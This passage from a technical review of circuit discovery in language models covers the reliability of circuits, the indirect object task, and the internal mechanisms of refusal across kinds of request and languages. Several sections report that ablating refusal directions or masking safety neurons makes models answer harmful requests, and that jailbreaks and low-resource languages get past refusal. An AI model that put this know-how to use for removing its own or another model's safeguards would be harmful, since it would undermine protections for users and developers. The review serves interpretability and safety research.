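The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. Circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP. So the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Differences in circuit size explain little of the low overlap between methods, since the sizes would have allowed an index of at least 0.65 for every model and task.

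Ablating the EAP-IG circuits reduced the models' accuracy by 56% beyond the random control, compared with 11% for the RelP circuits. This difference doesn't settle which method is better, because many of the EAP-IG circuits contained nearly all of a model's MLP blocks, and removing those would ruin performance on almost any task.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the noise to the arithmetic of EAP-IG. The method gives each step's gradient the same weight, even if the activation changes mostly in one step. In an invented example with two steps, the activation rises from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1.0, and the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second:

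EAP-IG score = 1.0 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1.0

conductance score = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Wu and colleagues prefer a score called conductance, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step and gives the true change in this example. When they drew several samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task, conductance circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG circuits, and often more.

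Circuits can also differ for other reasons unrelated to how the model does the task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing only the names in the prompts, or the order in which the search went through the heads, produced different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits from random resamples of one dataset overlapped less than circuits from paraphrased prompts, and that the problem was worse in larger models. A low overlap between the circuits for two groups of prompts therefore means little until we know how much the circuits for two samples from the same group overlap.

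Circuits can also produce similar results even when their connections differ. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in Gemma 2 2B to build vectors that change the model's behaviour. With new samples of prompts, the circuits' connections overlapped only partly (Jaccard index 0.58 to 0.77), but the resulting vectors were nearly the same (cosine similarity 0.90 to 0.97).

### The indirect object task

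The recipient task, called indirect object identification in this field, is the field's most studied example. A typical prompt is "After Anna and Tom left the cinema, Tom lent an umbrella to", and the correct next word is "Anna". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 of its 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. Name-mover heads attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use the fact that "Tom" appears twice to steer the name movers away from that name.

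This is one explanation for all prompts of the task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method starts from the heads that directly support the correct answer and works out why each one attended to the word it did. A head's attention score, before the model turns scores into weights, has the form

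score = (vector at the current token) × Ω × (vector at the earlier token)

where Ω is a matrix that belongs to the head and doesn't depend on the prompt. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into separate channels. Each vector is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so Franco and colleagues can calculate how much each component contributes through each channel. They call such a contribution a signal. They remove the most influential signals one at a time until the head's attention to the word falls below a threshold.

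Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "Anna" and the threshold is 10%. Removing one signal lowers the figure to 35%, and removing a second lowers it to 8%, below the threshold. The method adds both signals to the circuit, then repeats this process for the heads that sent them. It needs only one run of the model, with no second prompt for comparison. The circuits are incomplete because the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP block's signal.

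Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings, each with the two names in either order, and traced those that the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by similarity:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second.
- In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller groups according to the wording.
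- In Gemma 2 2B, neither feature separated the circuits cleanly.

The groups were clearer when Franco and colleagues compared signals than when they compared only lists of heads and MLP blocks. Much of the difference between prompts therefore lies in the signals between components.

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, copies the correct name whichever name comes first, but very different signals guide it in each case. When the correct name comes second, as in "After Tom and Anna left the cinema", four earlier heads mark "Anna" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark. When "Anna" comes first, it can't be marked this way, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These details are tentative because a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical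 check.

Ablating head 9.9 would have much the same effect for both name orders, but editing the heads that mark the second item should mainly affect one order. A study that tested only that order could report its result as a general finding about the task and be wrong about half the prompts. Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern in a multilingual model, which used mostly the same components but partly different signals across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese.

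Wu and colleagues scored the connections in GPT-2 small on individual prompts that test whether a verb agrees with its subject ("The book on the table" needs "is", not "are"). The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. This is compatible with the high reuse that Li and Subramani report, because they counted components, and two circuits can contain the same heads and MLP blocks but connect them differently.

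### Two mechanisms in one circuit

If prompts use different circuits, averaging over them should produce a mixture of those circuits, and the usual test, faithfulness, may not detect it. Faithfulness is a version of the sufficiency score on which 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

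| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores at least as well as each specialised circuit on that circuit's own task, so its scores don't show that it contains two mechanisms. Only 28% of its connections appeared in both specialised circuits, while 70% appeared in just one. A refusal circuit found using a mixed collection of harmful requests could likewise consist of several separate circuits, even if it had a high faithfulness score.

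### Does a stable circuit mean a better model?

Using different circuits for similar prompts might also be a sign that a model hasn't learned a general method. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes measuring this by dividing a task into subtasks, scoring every connection on each subtask, and averaging the rank correlation between the scores for pairs of subtasks. A model is stable if this average stays above a chosen level however the researcher divides the task.

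Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits (one to eight) in each of the two numbers. The circuits in Gemma 2 2B formed about five families at a correlation cut-off of 0.6. Problems with the longer number first belonged to a different family from those with it second. A model that had learned that order doesn't matter in addition would presumably treat both alike. Swapping the two numbers sometimes changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

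The number of families depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from one at 0.4 to almost 64 near 1. But the split between longer-first and longer-second problems appears early, and it matches a difference in accuracy that Sun measured separately.

A second experiment shows why circuit stability can't predict performance by itself. Sun gave Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Boolean expressions with and without brackets. In expressions whose only operator is "not", brackets never change the answer, yet when Sun added them, the model used different circuits and its performance dropped by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. The model again used different circuits, but its performance held up. Sun accepts that whether instability is desirable depends on the task.

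For refusal, we would need to know in advance which requests a good model should handle the same way. It isn't obvious that requests for help with breaking into a flat and with forging a prescription should share a circuit, and separate mechanisms might even make refusal harder to remove.

Sun also found that asking models to reason step by step made their circuits more stable on questions about sport. The subtasks in that experiment were random portions of one dataset, so the greater stability may only reflect less noisy scores.

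### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Averages over a task also give little weight to the prompts the model gets wrong. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong one of the two names in less than 1% of indirect object prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether four circuits for the task, including the one from Wang and colleagues, reproduce these errors.

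Under mean ablation of everything outside them, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half the errors. The circuits are therefore too good at the task to be accurate explanations of the model. An earlier study, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), found a similar mismatch. It tested the published circuit on two kinds of prompt that, according to the circuit's description, it shouldn't be able to solve. The circuit solved them and did much better than the full model.

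One possible reason is that the model only narrowly prefers its wrong answers, so any small disturbance could change them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model preferred by equally narrow margins, the gap shrank in several other tasks but remained in this one. The size of the gap also depends on the ablation method. Under resampling ablation, the circuit from Wang and colleagues reproduced 40.6% of the errors instead of 15.2%, but it also reproduced fewer of the correct answers.

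To find what the circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues then restored the outputs of omitted heads at 63 head-position combinations. On new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

The restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence, which should not affect who receives it. Replacing this information with that of the word "snack" led to the correct name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. The object seems to interfere with the S-inhibition heads, so that the name movers copy the wrong name.

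If a researcher tested a refusal circuit only on harmful requests that the model refuses, the circuit could have the same flaw. It might refuse requests that the full model answers, and those are the cases a developer most needs to explain.

### What would count as a change of mechanism

A different list of top components is weak evidence that a model has changed its method. It may differ because of sampling noise, because the prompts mention different things, or because one request is slightly above a cut-off and another slightly below.

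Rai and colleagues used a better test by checking whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt still works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the difficulty or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each in up to three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only, and 7 in neither.

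The seven cases are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because when a circuit transfers in only one direction, the larger mechanism may include the smaller one. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

Overlap was a poor guide to transfer and could not distinguish pairs that transferred both ways from those that transferred only one way. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for two-way pairs, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

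However, the test accounts for chance only in the prompts that Rai and colleagues used to evaluate a circuit, not in those they used to find it. A second circuit found with new prompts of the same variant might also have fallen short.

In the invented refusal example, a researcher could close this gap by finding several circuits on different random samples of break-in requests. Suppose these circuits all have a faithfulness between 0.85 and 0.92 on new break-in requests. If they score 0.84 on prescription requests, where the prescription circuit scores 0.88, the researcher has little reason to think the mechanism has changed, even if the two lists of heads have a Jaccard index of only 0.25. If they score 0.40, and the prescription circuit does equally badly on break-in requests, the model probably relies on different parts for the two crimes, though those parts may still carry out the same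 computation. The requests should include some that the model wrongly answers, since a circuit can score well on a test that leaves them out.

Even if head 14.3 belonged to both circuits, it would need a separate test, because it could be responding to different signals in each, as head 9.9 does in GPT-2 small. The researcher could give the head its inputs from a prescription request while the rest of the model processes the break-in request. If the head's output still supports refusal, it can use either set of signals. To find out whether it normally depends on different signals for the two requests, the researcher would remove the signals that matter for break-ins from both runs. If the head then stops supporting refusal of the break-in request but still supports refusal of the prescription request, it plays the same role in both but depends on different signals.

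## Whether refusal uses the same components across kinds of request and languages

A language model declines to help with break-ins and forged prescriptions because someone could get hurt. It declines other requests because it can't fulfil them, such as when a user asks it to transcribe a recording but hasn't attached one, or asks about its childhood, which a computer program doesn't have. People can also make harmful requests in other languages, such as Bengali, or put the harmful part in a picture. The refusal studies described so far mostly used harmful requests in English text, so they don't show whether the same components are involved in refusal in these other cases.

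### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request. Seven categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. The other four are incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, tasks the model can't perform, and questions that treat the model as a person. They used 32 prompts from each category and 32 benign ones, and read the activations just before the reply.

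In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the refusal directions for two categories of request was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It was 0.92 for hate speech and crime, but only 0.42 for hate speech and incomplete requests. Directions from different samples of the same category had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. Some of those samples must have shared prompts, because the smallest categories have only about 50, but that overlap can't explain so large a gap between same-category and cross-category similarities.

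A cosine similarity of 0.5 is weaker evidence that two directions are related than it seems, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same average over benign prompts. Suppose that average is (0, 0), the average for hate speech is (2, 0) and the average for incomplete requests is (1, 1.73). The two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though the averages for the two kinds of refused request are as far from each other as each is from the benign average.

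Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the model's activations while it answered 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the benign ones, whichever direction they used. They conclude that all the directions act as a single control, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

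Part of this agreement is a ceiling effect, since directions that make a model refuse everything all produce the same refusal rate. With weaker steering, Gemma refused 38% to 40% of benign prompts under the four non-safety directions and 56% to 82% under the seven safety ones. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about 50% even at full strength.

The directions had more distinct effects on how the model refused. Under the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests cited its limitations as an AI. Under the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear. In Llama-3-8B, however, the first direction produced more safety refusals than any other kind of refusal.

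The directions might instead reflect what the prompts are about. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then recalculated the directions. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted the refusals by 4 to 7 out of 50, and two had no effect. The kind of refusal therefore affects some of the directions, but the evidence is uneven.

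### What remains without the safety direction

Joad and colleagues also removed a direction derived from safety prompts and tested Gemma on prompts it had previously refused. Gemma still refused 0% to 15% of the prompts in the seven safety categories, but 34% to 45% in the other four. In those four, Llama refused 11% to 49% and Qwen refused 15% to 47%. The Llama and Qwen results are harder to interpret because the prompts were ones Gemma had refused, and the other two models may not have refused them all before the removal.

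Removing the safety direction therefore also removed more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals, which suggests that the categories rely partly on the same mechanism. The refusals that remained suggest that the overlap is incomplete, but some of them may not be refusals. For example, a model that is asked about its childhood and explains that it never had one has answered correctly. The classifier counted some replies like this, and some requests for clarification, as refusals when human annotators disagreed about them. Such replies might not need any refusal mechanism.

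The effect of removing a refusal direction depends heavily on the prompts used to estimate it. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction reversed at most 14% of refusals across all categories. Removing a direction built from prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset reversed 2%, while removing one built from different prompts in the same dataset reversed 76%. When removing one category's direction does not affect refusals in another category, the reason may therefore be a poor estimate of the direction rather than a separate mechanism.

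Joad and colleagues also say that a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models. According to their appendix, however, the highest figure came from a direction built from a single dataset, and the other two were the best of five attempts with specially selected prompts. Directions built from unselected mixtures reversed 27% to 46% of refusals on average. This is still evidence of a shared component, but one with a weaker effect.

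### A shared core with additions

To explain these results, Joad and colleagues propose that all categories of refusal share a core set of features, and that each category adds a few of its own. If every direction consisted of one shared feature and one unique feature in equal parts, any two directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Steering along either would strengthen the shared feature, making the model refuse, while the unique feature would affect the wording. This explanation is plausible, but the similarities alone can't confirm it, because the directions were all computed using the same benign average, which could also produce a similarity of 0.5.

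Their main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. At each of three layers in Gemma, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best separated refused from answered prompts in each of 11 categories. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists.

This probably overstates the size of the core. A sparse autoencoder leaves nearly all its features inactive at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may have to include many that hardly distinguish the two groups, and these could easily be the same for every category. The overlap among the top ten features, the number used for steering, would be more informative.

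Some shared features also seem to change meaning with the context. GPT-4 labelled the features from the prompts that activated them most. It described one feature as responding to requests for malware and doxxing when given prompts about crime, but to requests to translate or transcribe attached media when given prompts the model couldn't fulfil. A feature on all 11 lists may therefore respond to something more general than refusal, such as a request for a particular kind of text.

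### Judging harm and refusing

A model could recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. The main evidence for this, as described in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal disappeared while the harmfulness signal remained.

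The usual way of finding a refusal direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses. Joad and colleagues calculated one direction from harmful prompts the model refused and another from benign prompts it refused by mistake, comparing each set with benign prompts it answered. Both directions contrast refusing with answering, yet their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Much of the usual "refusal direction" may therefore represent harmfulness. The second direction varied more from sample to sample, but not enough to explain such a low similarity.

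Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". Gemma-2-9B refuses both, but its refusals usually mention danger in the first case and being a language model in the second. For each kind of request, they trained a classifier to separate it from neutral questions. The resulting directions were about 75 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.25.

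They then removed the autoencoder features most closely aligned with each direction:

| Features removed | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Aligned with the harm direction | 55% | 100% |
| Aligned with the self-reference direction | 95% | 35% |

This is a double dissociation, which most refusal studies lack, but it is based on at most 20 prompts of each kind. The second half is also weaker than it appears in the table. According to a language model's classification of the replies, removing the self-reference features mostly replaced outright refusals with evasive answers. Outright refusals fell from 65% to 40%, evasions rose from 35% to 50%, and only 10% of replies were neither. Gemma still seldom disclosed the requested information.

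Khindkar and Povarova also added the harm direction while the model answered questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced at most 2.2 such words. In the reverse experiment, phrases like "as an AI" rose from 0.2 to 2.8 in refusals of harmful requests. Khindkar and Povarova describe this second effect as about ten times smaller, but the first increase is only about three times the second, and the second is larger relative to its starting point. Both experiments show that wording can change while the decision to refuse stays the same.

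They also asked whether the two kinds of refusal have separate circuits or whether separate detectors feed a single "refuser". Removing features at an early, a middle and a late layer gave different patterns for the two directions, which they take as support for separate circuits. But detectors at different depths would also produce different patterns. At the late layer, removing the harm features increased compliance with both kinds of request by similar amounts (0.75 and 0.65 on a five-point scale). This is what we would expect if there were a shared refuser late in the network, so the experiment doesn't rule one out.

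### Safety neurons in different languages

Models often refuse a request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. The components behind refusal might differ between languages, or the same components might receive a weaker signal.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for safety neurons in the attention layers, counting each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. For each language, they took the 3% of neurons in each layer whose removal most changed the model's output on harmful requests, then discarded any also in the top 3% for benign requests. The remaining neurons were less than 0.3% of the total. For each language other than English, they called a neuron "shared" if it was also on the English list.

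Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, searched the MLP blocks instead and used a stricter definition of sharing. They scored each output of an MLP weight matrix by how much more active it was on unsafe prompts than on safe ones:

score = *z*(difference ÷ spread) + *z*(difference)

The spread is how much the activation varies within each group of prompts, and *z* rescales each term so that different weight matrices are comparable. They kept the top 5,000 neurons for each of six languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. The neurons on all six lists form the safety kernel, which has about 1,050 neurons in Qwen3-8B and about 1,360 in Llama-3.1-8B.

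Six random lists of that length would almost certainly have no neuron in common. The six lists for Llama contain only about 8,400 different neurons, compared with 30,000 if none overlapped. Leaving one language out enlarged the kernel by between 4% (Italian) and 18% (Bengali), so no single language determines its size.

Both groups masked the neurons and tested the models on MultiJail, a multilingual collection of harmful requests. The figures are increases in the percentage of requests that received an unsafe answer:

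| Study | Model | Each language's full set masked | Shared neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (attention) | Qwen3-8B | 33 points | 12 points |
| Zhang and colleagues (attention) | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 points | 6 points |
| Xie and colleagues (MLP) | Qwen3-8B | 60 points | 53 points |
| Xie and colleagues (MLP) | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 points | 45 points |

Masking random neurons always changed the figure by less than 3 points. The shared neurons have only a sixth to a third of the effect of the full sets, although Zhang and colleagues call the effects comparable. This ratio is approximate because only the averages for the full sets include English. The kernel, by contrast, contains about a quarter of the neurons but accounts for nearly nine tenths of the full effect.

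One possible explanation is that attention has to detect dangerous words, which look different in each language, while the MLP blocks act on meanings shared across languages. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different scores and sets of languages.

The kernel may also matter simply because its neurons rank highly, rather than because they are shared. A neuron on all six lists probably ranks near the top of each, and masking high-ranking neurons should do the most damage. Masking an equal number of high-scoring neurons from outside the kernel would test this. As with circuits, the differences between languages also need to be compared with the differences between two lists from the same language.

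### Transfer between languages and to images

If the kernel does the same job in every language, adding its activity from one language should reduce unsafe answers in another. Xie and colleagues averaged the kernel's activity during English and Chinese refusals and added it while the models answered requests in other languages. Unsafe answers fell from 20% to 12% in Qwen3-8B, from 36% to 31% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 3% in Gemma-2-9B. This might also make the models refuse harmless requests, so a fair test needs to include those as well.

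They also trained models to refuse by changing only the kernel's outputs. In five languages that they hadn't used to find the kernel, unsafe answers fell from 14% to 9% in Qwen and from 19% to 5% in Llama. But training the same number of neurons chosen from English alone worked almost as well. Across the languages in that comparison, 8.3% of Qwen's answers were still unsafe, compared with 7.5% after training the kernel. For Llama, the figures were 6.8% and 5.3%. Safety training therefore transfers between languages even when the trained neurons weren't chosen for being shared.

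Zhang and colleagues found similar transfer when they trained only the English safety neurons and left one language out of the training data. With Bengali left out, Llama's rate of unsafe answers in Bengali fell from about 70% to about 14%. In a separate test, training random neurons reduced Llama's unsafe answers on MultiJail from 31% to 13%, while training the safety neurons reduced them to 2%. The choice of neurons made a difference, but training can create a safety mechanism where there was none, so it provides weaker evidence than masking about what the original model used.

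Ifebi and colleagues examined internal signals of harmfulness and refusal in three models across 18 languages. Probes could usually detect harmful requests, except in the languages with the least training data. Among these, accuracy fell towards chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the later layers. In languages such as Hindi and Turkish, the probes worked well even under conditions where the models often complied with harmful requests. A refusal direction from English also separated harmful from harmless requests in many other languages, but hardly at all in those with the least data. They conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but receives too little input. That fits their results, though a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

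They also measured the angle between the directions that signal harm in English and in other languages, which was 40 to 65 degrees for languages with plenty of training data and 85 to 90 degrees for those with the least. Two random directions in a space this large would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so even 65 degrees indicates substantial sharing. As with the lists of neurons, interpreting the angles requires a comparison between two samples of the same language.

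Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, looked for safety neurons in models that accept both pictures and text in ten languages. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking these neurons raised unsafe answers from 31% to 51% when the harm was mainly in the picture, and from 20% to 58% when it was mainly in the text. Masking random neurons had little effect. The model did about as well on mathematics and image questions after either kind of masking, so the safety neurons weren't just neurons it needed for every task.

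Shi and colleagues describe the overlap in safety neurons between languages, and between pictures and text, as moderate. They report that safety neurons found in one setting partly improve safety in another. This suggests that models use some of the same components for pictures and text. But a neuron that matters for both could be detecting the harmful subject without helping to produce the refusal.

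### One mechanism or several

These results could come from one mechanism whose inputs and wording vary, or from several mechanisms that converge on one output. The difference is partly how early they converge. Every refusal ends by making certain words more likely, so even completely separate mechanisms must converge by the last layer. Steering every kind of request towards refusal therefore can't show that there is one mechanism, because a strong enough intervention near the output would work in either case.

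The evidence favours a largely shared mechanism for refusing the same harmful request in different languages, at least those with enough training data. Masking the kernel has an effect in all six languages, and activity from English and Chinese refusals has some effect in others. The evidence for a shared mechanism across different kinds of request is weaker. Something shared contributes to both safety and non-safety refusals in Gemma, but the dissociation between harmful requests and questions about the model suggests that refusals of these two kinds at least begin separately.

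A better test would remove the components that recognise one kind of request, then restore the later components that are suspected of being shared across kinds. Suppose the invented model refuses the break-in request with probability 0.90, and removing the components that recognise burglary lowers this to 0.20. With those components still removed, the researcher restores the suspected shared components to their values from the intact run. If the probability of refusal rises to 0.85, the burglary components work mainly through the shared ones. If it reaches only 0.25, most of their effect passes through other components. The researcher would then repeat the test with a question about the system prompt, removing the components that recognise that kind of question and restoring the same shared ones.

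Chu and colleagues did part of this test when they swapped the outputs of detection heads and measured the change in refusal heads, but they used only harmful requests in English. Repeating the full test at successive layers, for several kinds of request and several languages, would show how early the routes to refusal meet. Restoring everything in the last layer would bring back any refusal, so the result is informative only if restoring a small set of components well before the last layer is enough to do the same.

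The researcher could also swap the shared components' values between the two requests. If these components carry only a general signal to refuse, the model should still refuse both requests and give the appropriate reason for each. If it instead cites the illegality of burglary when refusing to reveal its system prompt, the supposedly shared components also carry the reason for refusing.

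## When several circuits can do the same job

A search for the invented model's refusal circuit may return different connections for break-in requests than for prescription requests, even if the model refuses both in the same way. One reason is sampling noise. Another is that many circuits may pass the tests for a task, in which case each search returns one of them and a trivial change in the prompts can determine which.

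### One copying task, 75 circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In a shortened version, "lamp river stone cloud paper lamp river" should lead to "stone".

They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. Using three sets of prompts per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they found 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, tests each connection between components and removes it if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold.

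| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The overlaps are Jaccard indices for connections. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits for different bands, and only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches on a band. Yet a circuit from one search did almost exactly as well on the prompts from another. So most of the structural difference is noise in the search, and word frequency adds a little.

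The average accuracies hide one sizeable difference in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the difference reversed in four of the five models. Their explanation is probably right, but the circuits are not fully interchangeable if some of them lose 20 points on rare words.

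They also looked for a common core of connections shared across conditions. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Those that appeared in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. The three-condition core isn't necessarily small, since in the agreement study it had about as many connections as a typical circuit.

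Another test added connections labeled "band-specific" to the all-five core. The gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the connections came from. However, in all five models, the gain on the original band equals the whole gap between the core and a full circuit, to two decimal places. We would expect this if the test had added everything in the circuit outside the core, including connections that several bands share. The large gains on other bands would then be less surprising.

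Their other evidence comes from swapping the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the bands matched. But they report this for the layer where the swap worked best, which in Pythia-410M was the 23rd of 24. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the result is weak evidence about how the model computed it.

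One real difference was that the models' answers settled later for rare words, by about 29% of the network's depth in Pythia-1.4B. The same circuit can therefore take more layers to reach an answer on some inputs than on others.

### Would the test notice a real difference?

A test that always finds circuits interchangeable would be useless, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where the mechanisms differ. They trained ten tiny transformers on prompts that start with one of two cue tokens. One cue means "copy the word that followed this one earlier", and the other means "ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table".

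Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads broke copying but not the table, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. This double dissociation established, before anyone searched for circuits, that the rules relied on different parts of the model.

The usual procedure then detected the difference in all six. Circuits from repeated searches on one rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. They scored 58% on each other's prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. The procedure can therefore detect a clean split between heads and MLP blocks, but two mechanisms that share most of their parts would be harder to tell apart.

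The transfer test could also miss differences in the token positions where a connection is used. ACDC keeps or drops each connection at all token positions. If the model used a connection at one position for rare words and at another for common words, a transferred circuit would include it at both, and the circuits for rare and common words would look interchangeable. A separate check found only tiny differences between bands in where the shared connections mattered, but Bayat Makou and colleagues say they did not test for specialisation by position. Their results therefore can't show whether the model uses the same components from token to token.

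Copying may also be an unusually uniform task. In the transfer tests by Rai and colleagues, all nine pairs of copying variants transferred in both directions, but only three of 21 pairs did so on the indirect object task.

### Keeping a connection or keeping a component

Whether two circuits look equally good depends on which connections carry normal outputs during the evaluation. Suppose head 14.3 sends its output to 200 later components, and the circuit includes its connections to three of them. In an edge-level evaluation, those three receive the head's normal output, and the other 197 receive its output from an altered prompt. In a source-level evaluation, all 200 receive the normal output, because the head belongs to the circuit.

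In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. A researcher relying on the source-level figure would think that these shared connections explained nearly all of the performance, when most of it came from other connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level evaluation as the main measure, which is right for claims about connections. The source-level figure may be more relevant to a developer who plans to edit whole heads, since changing a head changes all its outputs. But that figure can't show which outputs matter, and Li and Subramani found that sets of whole components can look much the same for unrelated tasks.

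### Searching for a circuit unlike the last one

Repeated searches find different circuits by accident. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues look for them deliberately. They use a stricter definition, in which a circuit has to do the task with every other connection set to zero. (They call such a circuit a sheaf.)

Their method gives each connection an adjustable score between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that it stays on, and trains all the scores together. The training minimises

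loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

The fidelity term is high if the circuit gets the task wrong, and the sparsity term is high if it has many connections. The completeness term is high if the rest of the model can still do the task without the circuit. The overlap term is new:

overlap = sum of the scores of connections in earlier circuits ÷ number of connections in the model

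Suppose a model has 100 connections and the first search selected ten. If the second search gives those ten a score of 0.9 each, the overlap term is 9/100 = 0.09. If it gives them 0.1 each, the term is 0.01. The second search can still reuse one of the ten connections, but only if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

In GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits for the indirect object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500. Both chose the correct name every time. They shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. Much of the variety was therefore present without the penalty.

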